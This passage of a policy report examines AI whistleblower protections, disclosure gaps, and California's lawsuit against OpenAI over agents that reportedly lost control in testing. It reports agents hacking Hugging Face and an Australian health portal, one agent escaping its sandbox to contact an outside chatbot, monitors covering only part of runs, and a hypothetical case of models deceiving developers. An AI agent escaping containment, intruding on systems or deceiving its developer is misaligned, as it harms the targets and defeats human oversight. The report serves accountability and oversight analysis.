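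The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* points out that these incidents were not necessarily all successful cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the published accounts do not explain how OpenAI counted them.

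According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard of no more than a third of them. On 16 September, two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI's replies quoted in the news do not explain the difference between 27 and 80. The other incidents might fall outside the framework, or OpenAI might still have been reviewing them.

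Another allegation is that an agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. The state says OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored the run without revealing how long an agent could continue after being detected.

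### Did OpenAI withhold information?

California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to the state's claims, reported by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with material that was already public, including its own blog posts. The state says the rest was a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. If this is accurate, OpenAI gave investigators only material it had already shared outside the company, and none of the internal logs and messages that could show how its monitoring worked.

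OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says that it briefed the Attorney General's office several times and that it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees and points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri also told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. In a statement to CBS News for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he said OpenAI would continue to engage constructively with the Attorney General's office.

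OpenAI could have given several briefings but produced few documents. In a briefing, the company chooses what to explain, and investigators cannot easily check what it leaves out. The dispute over the subpoenas doesn't prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, because companies often object to broad requests or take months to answer them. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

### Does the lawsuit rely on SB 53 or on a whistleblower?

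The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, including violations of other laws. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which might violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its framework. But coverage by Reuters, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK does not mention an SB 53 claim.

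Bonta may have found the older laws easier to use. SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies only to certain subjects and has a good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it.

The older laws also offer different remedies. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. An order to change its testing would matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size than a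 penalty that small.

Nothing public suggests that an employee's report led to the lawsuit. The state attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI itself. It also quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but that general warning isn't evidence of what happened during a test. A confidential report could still have prompted some of the state's questions without appearing in the complaint.

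When Bonta's office announced the lawsuit, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### How could an insider help an investigator?

An investigator who does not know how a company works has to ask for documents in general terms, such as "all records concerning the monitoring of AI agents". A large developer might have millions of these. Its lawyers can object that the request is too broad, or hand over the easiest records first.

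The engineer in the example of the 60% monitor could help the investigator request specific documents. He could explain that his team sends managers a coverage report every Monday, give its name, and warn that the underlying logs are deleted after 90 days. The investigator could then demand the reports for particular weeks and tell the company to keep the logs. The company would struggle to claim that it had no such reports, and a judge would be more likely to enforce a demand for a dozen named documents than one for everything about monitoring.

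In the OpenAI case, an insider might know where the company keeps its records of the 80 incidents and what it counts as a loss of control. The state alleges that OpenAI either ignored or missed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and an insider might know which it did. The evidence would depend on the answer. There may be a message showing that an employee saw the signs and managers told her to continue, or, if nobody looked at the alerts, a list of unopened ones.

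The timing of a tip also matters. Myrow reports that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Such a demand works better if an employee has already told the authority which systems automatically delete old data.

An employee can often identify a document without copying it. If the document also contains trade secrets, this is safer because it gives the company less reason to accuse her of mishandling information. But it is less persuasive, since the investigator has to trust that the document exists and shows what she says. She may need to give details such as its date, who received it and which figure contradicts the filing.

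### New York's appeal to AI workers

In 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure online portal. She cited cybersecurity, economic and broader safety risks.

Mondaq lists the laws her office says it could use. One is the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, which takes effect in January 2027. Until then, she can rely on a state law that requires reasonable security for personal data, a federal law against hacking, and her general power to bring civil cases.

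These laws fit some disclosure gaps better than others. An employee could report that her company stores New Yorkers' personal data insecurely. But a company's failure to run a promised test for biological weapons risk involves no hacking or exposed personal data, so before 2027 James might have to argue that the company had deceived the public.

The portal accepts complaints about "unsafe" conduct, but filing one does not by itself protect a worker from dismissal. Protection depends on which state's employment law applies. New York's law is broader than California's because it covers contractors and reports of dangers to public health or safety, as LawAI notes. A contract red-teamer in New York would therefore have a better chance of protection than one in San Francisco.

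A safety researcher employed in California could also use the portal, but her protection may depend on what she reports. Section 1102.5 probably protects her if she reports a violation of law, because James's office is a government agency. If she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, she has to rely on section 1107.1, which does not list another state's attorney general as a recipient.

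### What can the public see?

Californians can normally ask to see government documents under the state's Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts from that act covered employees' reports, companies' incident reports, and companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This exemption does not cover reports by other employees, such as the engineer, but the Public Records Act itself exempts complaints to the Attorney General and records of his investigations.

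An exemption lets the state refuse a request, but it doesn't stop the Attorney General from using information in court. The public learned that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control because Bonta included the figure in a lawsuit. If he had closed the investigation instead, researchers might never have learned of it.

Starting in 2027, OES must also publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. Both must aggregate and anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality.

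Suppose OES reports that it reviewed four incidents in a year, three of which involved a model deceiving its developer. Readers would learn that such deception happens, but not which companies were involved, whether those companies' filings had been accurate, or how the deception was discovered. California has so few large frontier developers that OES might have to leave out even basic details to avoid identifying one.

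If OES reports no incidents, that will also be hard to interpret. There may have been none, or companies may have decided that what happened did not meet the narrow legal definition. The Attorney General's report could help. If it showed that several covered employees had reported hidden incidents in a year when companies reported none, researchers would have reason to doubt the companies' figure, even without knowing which company was involved.

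The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and source code it obtains from companies. The EU's general law on access to documents also has exceptions for investigations and commercial interests. The AI Office may therefore learn a company's methods in great detail while researchers know only what the company publishes.

### When the authority learns the method but the public does not

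A report can have three useful results: the authority learns what the company does, the company corrects its filing, or the public learns what the company does. The first is the easiest to achieve, but it does not guarantee the others.

In the example of the 60% monitor, suppose the company's framework says, "We monitor every internal agent run." The engineer reports the gap to the Attorney General, who asks the company about it. The company privately confirms the figure. Several things could happen next:

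| What happens next | Is the framework now accurate? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|
| The company connects the missing servers | Yes, without any change to the text | Nothing |
| The company changes the text to "where appropriate" and still monitors 60% | Yes | That the wording changed |
| The company publishes the figure and explains how it fixed the problem | Yes | The method and how it failed |
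| The state sues and the case settles early | Depends on the settlement | The allegations and probably the terms |
| The state sues and the case goes to trial | Probably | Probably the figure |

The Attorney General might reasonably close the case once the servers are connected, since that makes everyone safer. But readers of the framework would still not know that it had been false, perhaps for months. Researchers who had relied on it to estimate how well companies monitor their agents would keep using the wrong figure.

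The company could also respond by weakening the promise in its framework. It would have to publish a justification for the new wording within 30 days, but could say it was matching its monitoring to the level of risk. The framework would no longer be false, though two in five runs would still be unmonitored. The change would also make another report harder, because an engineer who noticed that coverage had fallen to 40% might no longer have a broken promise to report.

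An authority may have good reasons not to publish what it learns. An attacker could use a list of unmonitored servers, and if only a handful of people knew the coverage figure, publishing it could help the company identify the engineer. The security risk is much smaller once the company has fixed the problem. The risk to the engineer may remain, though the authority could reduce it by waiting or by publishing a less exact figure.

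A lawsuit can reveal more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's case could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents. But the documents go to the lawyers first, and courts often let companies keep trade secrets confidential. The public mostly sees what the lawyers file openly or present at trial. If OpenAI and the state settle first, as Myrow warns, much of the evidence may never become public.

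Outsiders sometimes learn about companies' methods without an authority's help. Johnson reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Researchers can learn more about actual practice from this testimony than from many safety frameworks, but they cannot tell from it which companies work this way or how often their monitors miss something.

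## What keeps employees silent, and which changes are proposed?

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once.

The survey is weak evidence about frontier developers. "AI workers" could include people who build ordinary business software, and an accuracy concern may only be about a chatbot's wrong answer. Raising a concern in a meeting is also a much smaller step than writing to the Attorney General.

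AIWI and Coventry University have designed a more relevant survey, an anonymous questionnaire about barriers to speaking up for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It includes questions that only people at these companies should be able to answer, which helps to filter out impostors. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and does not appear to have published any results. Even this survey may not show how common silence is, because the most frightened employees may not answer it.

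### Doubt about the legal threshold

A safety researcher in California who sees a danger that breaks no law must decide whether it could meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. If the danger falls below that threshold, federal law is unlikely to help her. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, though some protect workers in particular industries, such as railroads.

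The main proposal for changing this is a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
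- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

The bill sets no minimum number of casualties, so the security engineer in the earlier example, who found that her company guarded its model weights badly, could report this without predicting that anyone would be hurt. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" danger for decades, and courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

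They describe the bill as protecting employees who disclose such a danger, but its text covers something slightly narrower, a *failure to respond* to the danger. If a researcher gets an alarming test result in the morning and tells a federal agency that afternoon, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she told her manager first and kept a record of the reply.

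The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. If a company violated SB 53 by skipping a test, an employee who reported it would have the bill's protection only if she reasonably believed that skipping the test also broke federal law or was a poor response to a substantial danger. Otherwise, she would have to rely on section 1102.5.

A lower threshold would probably lead to more mistaken reports. Experts disagree about how dangerous some models are, and a company may have to spend weeks answering an agency's questions about a risk that turns out to be small. The bill limits the harm from such reports by requiring a reasonable belief and by protecting only reports made to the government or within the company, not those made to a newspaper.

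### What else would the federal bill do?

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the US Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they could go to a supervisor or a colleague they reasonably believe has the power to investigate or act.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. The burdens of proof are those in the federal aviation whistleblower law, which has the same two steps as SB 53.

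If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill gives her a clearer right to money than SB 53 does and, like SB 53, could allow her to return to work before the case ends. It adopts the aviation law's procedures, under which the Department of Labor can order the company to reinstate her if it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated. The company's objection does not suspend her reinstatement.

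*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that asked the Senate's health and labor committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the Act by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the Act as still pending on 5 November.

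The bill will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Grassley will therefore have less control over what the Senate considers, but three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats and could reintroduce it. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defense bill at the start of December.

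### Identification within a small team

An anonymous report often contains enough detail to identify its author. Suppose a report mentions a figure from a document that 12 people received and a remark from a meeting that four of them attended. The company then has four suspects, and perhaps only one of them has complained before.

AI tools make it faster to search for employees who leak information. According to AIWI, insiders told journalists in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team reportedly used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal records and identify which employees could have seen that information. AIWI compiled its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

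Employees may also worry about showing any interest in whistleblowing. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took training on the company's internal reporting process.

An outside firm could run the reporting channel so that the company never holds the whistleblower's network address or login, though this does not help if the report's contents identify her. Lawmakers could also forbid companies from trying to identify who wrote a protected report, which SB 53 does not explicitly do. The federal bill does not even require an internal channel. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page about whistleblowing policies, notes that two whistleblower lawyers, Stephen Kohn and Sophie Luskin, have urged Congress to add this requirement.

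Companies have a good argument against a broad ban on tracing. If someone leaks the design of a model, security staff need to search their logs, and they may not know until they finish whether they are looking for a thief or a whistleblower. A narrower ban could allow the search but forbid the company from using it to identify who wrote to an authority. That rule would be hard to enforce, because the search happens inside the company and a manager can act on a suspicion without writing it down.

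### Confidentiality terms and unvested equity

In the Movchan survey, 40% gave fear of losing equity or vesting as a reason for their silence. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest over several years, so an employee who is dismissed can lose unvested shares. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo's nearly $2 million in equity was 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI has since narrowed its agreements. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said its confidentiality clauses could still affect some public disclosures but made exceptions for reports inside the company or to regulators (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). It also said it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where a current or former employee had agreed to one that bound both sides.

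The federal bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive the rights it grants, including terms that require employees to go to private arbitration before seeking relief. Arbitration usually takes place out of public view, so this could also help outsiders learn about disputes.

Unvested shares are a harder problem because the company can take them away simply by dismissing the employee, without a special clause. The bill does not mention shares, so a court would have to decide whether those that would have vested since her dismissal count as lost pay, which the company must double, or as ordinary damages. By then, she might have gone years without them. Reinstatement during the case could be worth more to her than doubled pay at the end.

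Confidentiality agreements also have legitimate uses. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trained its latest model. The bill would leave these agreements in force against disclosures to competitors, journalists and the public. But unlike the EU Directive, it has no rule about how much secret material a whistleblower may give an authority. Limiting this to what is needed to show the problem would protect companies better, and employees would know what they could safely send.

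### Do employees know their own company's policy?

A company can give its staff more protection than the law requires, but only if they know about it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that a large share did not know or understand their companies' reporting systems. One wrote in an anonymous survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

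The Future of Life Institute's survey, from November 2025, asked companies to describe their policies. Four answered most of the questions:

| What the company said about its policy | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers breaches of its public safety framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers safety concerns that may break no policy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
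| Covers misleading communications and gaps between public claims and internal practice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specifies technical protection for anonymous reports | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protects reports outside the company | Yes | Only to a regulator | Yes | Yes |

The companies gave these answers themselves, and nobody has tested them against how the companies handle real reports. OpenAI said it protected outside disclosures broadly, but the policy passage it quoted covers only disclosures to government agencies that enforce laws. An employee who took that answer as permission to call a journalist could be making a serious mistake.

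The third row describes disclosure gaps almost exactly, and OpenAI did not say that its policy covered them. This has mattered less in California since January 2026, when SB 53 made some misleading safety statements illegal, because OpenAI's policy covers violations of law. xAI's policy covered only violations of law, so before SB 53 it might not have covered an employee's report that the company had broken its own safety framework.

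OpenAI and xAI also said their policies set no deadlines for acknowledging or resolving a report. SB 53 now requires monthly updates for covered employees who use the anonymous channel, but other staff may still depend on their company's policy.

AIWI graded OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. None of the six had published data on how well its system worked. AIWI graded only openness, so OpenAI's lead does not mean that its system is the safest to use. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's policy for being general and offering few specific guarantees. It also objected that the reporting channels ran through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI if a report led to a lawsuit. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff could also go to a board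 member or a third party.

Anthropic has since published one of its policies. According to AIWI, it covers how staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy, while other violations fall under policies that are not public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes an anonymous channel for these reports, an emergency response system, and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An employee who notices a problem with a framework filed under a state law, rather than with the Responsible Scaling Policy, may have to work out which channel to use.

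Even less is known about Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions. For Alibaba, it found only a general rule in the company's code of ethics that staff should report violations to the compliance officer and will not suffer retaliation.

AIWI wants companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and then statistics on reports, outcomes and retaliation complaints. It argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, which seems right. Publishing statistics is also feasible, since 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI did so. A small AI company might reasonably worry that a figure such as "two reports about model security" would point to particular people, but it could combine categories or years.

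Publishing a policy does not make people trust it. Another insider told AIWI that employees who use official channels can expect "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A company could reassure staff more by publishing what share of employees who made reports still worked there two years later.

### Knowledge split between teams, and audit interviews

Sometimes people stay silent because no single employee knows enough to notice that a disclosure is wrong. For example, a policy specialist might tell the state that a monitor covers every internal run, when only an engineer knows that it covers 60%. Better protection against dismissal would not help either of them notice the error.

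Companies could partly solve this by showing each technical team the sentences in filings that describe its work and asking the team to confirm them. If a summary is confidential, the team would need to see only the part about its own work. Such checks would also make it harder for managers to claim later that they had honestly believed a false statement.

An outside auditor could interview staff and combine what each of them knows. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, and a federal bill described below would also require outside review. An auditor could ask the policy specialist where the claim about monitoring came from, then ask the engineer what the monitor covers. Neither employee would have to accuse the company or know that their answers conflicted.

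Interviews could also make it harder to identify which employee disclosed a problem. If an auditor speaks to 30 people and later asks for the coverage reports, the company cannot easily tell who mentioned them. Employees who would never file a complaint might also answer an auditor's direct question truthfully.

An auditor who interviews employees at random will probably miss a gap that only a few specialists know about. Suppose a company has 400 technical staff and the auditor chooses 30 at random. If 20 people know about the gap, there is about an 80% chance that the auditor will interview at least one of them. If only three know, the chance falls to about 21%. The auditor would do better to choose some people by their job, such as whoever maintains the monitoring logs.

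These figures give only the chance of meeting someone who knows, and that person may still say nothing. The fears that stop employees from reporting could also affect what they tell an auditor, especially if a manager sits in on the interview or the company chooses who takes part. In California, neither section 1102.5 nor section 1107.1 lists private auditors among the people to whom employees can make protected disclosures. A law that relied on staff interviews would need to protect employees for what they said in them.

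Companies might object that interviews take researchers' time and give auditors secrets they don't need. An auditor checking whether a monitor covers every run rarely needs to know how the company designed its model, so the law could limit questions to the commitments under review. There is no good evidence yet on how many disclosure gaps such interviews would reveal at an AI company.

### A career in a small industry, and financial rewards

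Fear of being blacklisted was the most common reason for staying silent, at 42%, in the Movchan survey figures that Mousicos cites. An AI safety researcher may have only a few possible employers, whose staff know one another, so she could win a whistleblower case and still not find another job in the field.

AIWI followed six named whistleblowers from AI and other technology companies. Three later founded organizations, and one still works for the company where they raised concerns. Another, Lukasz Krupski, reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but remained unemployed. The six were chosen because their stories are well known, so their cases cannot show what usually happens to whistleblowers. People who quietly left the industry are less likely to be included.

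The federal bill would forbid an employer from blacklisting someone for a protected report, even after she had left. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, so the ban probably would not apply to a rival company that has never paid her and turns her down because of her reputation. Extending the ban to recruitment would help in principle, but rejected applicants rarely learn why a company chose someone else. Only one AI company in the Future of Life Institute's survey said its policy explicitly prohibited blacklisting.

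Rewards would address the problem differently, by compensating whistleblowers for the career they might lose. When a person's information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not offer rewards, according to The Legal 500. Employees exposed a much larger share of fraud cases in health care than in other industries, which suggests that money can encourage people to report.

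The SEC's formula would not work well with SB 53's penalties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a case with one violation would not pass the SEC's threshold. If California ignored the threshold and paid 30%, the whistleblower would get at most $300,000, about 15% of what Kokotajlo risked. The EU's AI Act has no reward program, but a reward of 10% of a €600 million fine under the Act would be €60 million. For rewards to matter much to well-paid researchers, California would need larger penalties or a separate fund.

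Rewards could also encourage opportunistic reports, or tempt employees to go straight to the government before the company has a chance to fix a problem. On the second risk, AIWI cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three quarters of award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. That figure is reassuring, but it excludes people whose tips did not lead to an award. A program could discourage weak reports by paying only when a violation is proved, as the SEC does. But then it would pay nothing for a warning about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, which may be the report the public most needs.

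Some AI employees may soon be able to use the SEC's own program more easily. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year. If they do, a false safety statement that misled investors could violate securities law as well as SB 53, and the financial penalties could be far larger.

### Contractors and contact with evaluators

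SB 53 does not protect contractors, although they run some of the tests that companies describe in their filings. The federal bill protects them if they are individuals whom the company pays. Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor protection as an improvement made by the defense bill amendment, but the original bill already includes independent contractors.

Staff of an outside testing firm would be in a weaker position. Because the firm pays them, the bill would stop it from punishing them. But the developer pays the firm rather than its staff, so it could probably stop using the firm after a disclosure without breaking the law. The EU Directive addresses this by giving the firm some protection too.

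Company policies may already fill part of the gap. All three companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about who is protected said they covered contractors. A contract red-teamer could therefore have more protection on paper under the policy of the company she wants to report than under California law, though it is less clear how she would enforce the policy.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects an employee who tells an outside evaluator, such as METR, about a problem. The October dismissals at OpenAI drew attention to this gap. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence two days earlier, and that one of its four commitments was to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. If companies rely on evaluators to reassure the public, employees need to know what they can tell those evaluators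 without losing their jobs.

Lawmakers could solve this by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. An evaluator would often understand a technical problem sooner than a government office would, and could test the employee's claim. "A Right to Warn" proposed something similar in 2024.

The strongest reason for caution about protecting disclosures to evaluators is that evaluators work with competing companies. An engineer who explains why a model is hard to monitor may have to describe a new design, and the evaluator's staff might later advise or join a rival. The law could require evaluators to keep what they learn confidential and ban them from using it for other clients. It could also require employees to use a secure channel and protect only disclosures relevant to a safety problem. These rules would have been clearer to OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed than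 "established company procedures".

Evaluators can't subpoena documents or fine anyone, and they may depend on the developer for future access. Protecting employees who contact evaluators would therefore work best if evaluators could pass serious concerns to an authority without the company's permission.

### Would federal law weaken state protections?

States have adopted AI safety laws faster than Congress, and these laws affect what employees can safely report. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, companies that breach their duties under it will be violating state law. New York's general whistleblower law is already broader than California's, so workers in New York will be able to report more than most Californians can. In Illinois, the main advantage of SB 315 for employees may be the yearly audit, which gives an outsider a reason to ask them questions.

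The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, could replace much of this. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent verification organizations. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original authors, said it would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

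The bill grew out of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act, which also had whistleblower protections. The draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would let them keep general laws on matters such as privacy and consumer protection. A law like section 1102.5, which covers every industry, seems more likely to survive such a ban than SB 53's chapter on AI employees.

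But a surviving whistleblower law is less useful if the conduct an employee wants to report is no longer illegal. Suppose Congress overrode SB 53's requirement that companies follow their frameworks. Section 1102.5 would still be in force, but if an engineer saw his company skip a promised test, the company might not be breaking any law. His protection would then depend on whether Congress had created an equivalent federal duty.

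The latest version of the bill may override fewer state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict, and that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Under that version, courts might have to decide what "less strict" means for employees, because a federal law could require better incident reports than California does while protecting fewer people who expose a false one.

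Another proposal is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and strongly opposes the draft, says it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. He says this would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the proposal better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws.

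Wiblin's criticism is mostly about who could stop a dangerous model, but the draft would also affect employees. Even if it left state employment law alone, it would remove many of the state duties that employees can now report companies for breaching. Engineers and other staff outside safety teams would lose the most, because they are protected only when they report a violation.

### Candid debate inside the company

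Protecting whistleblowers could make employees more careful about what they tell one another. Safety researchers often need to say things like "this monitor is useless" before they know whether it is true. If a colleague might send that message to the Attorney General, researchers could write less down, and managers might share bad news with fewer people. Fewer employees could then notice a disclosure gap.

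Some AI company employees already share their concerns in private. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a colleague wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to The Irish Times. The newspaper also reported that researchers at several companies were discussing their fears in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some had formed a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Acting together may reduce the risk to any one person's career, but messages between employees of competing companies are not protected reports and could give a company a legitimate reason to investigate.

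Some evidence suggests that more internal reporting does not harm companies. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms, which found that those with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Better-run companies may simply receive more reports, so this does not prove that the reports prevented fines or lawsuits. But the finding makes it less likely that many complaints are a sign of a failing company.

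A company can reduce the harm to candid debate by recording concerns along with how it resolved them. If an engineer calls a monitor useless and a colleague shows the next day that it works, the full exchange helps the company answer a mistaken report. If nobody replies to the engineer, an investigator has a good reason to ask why.
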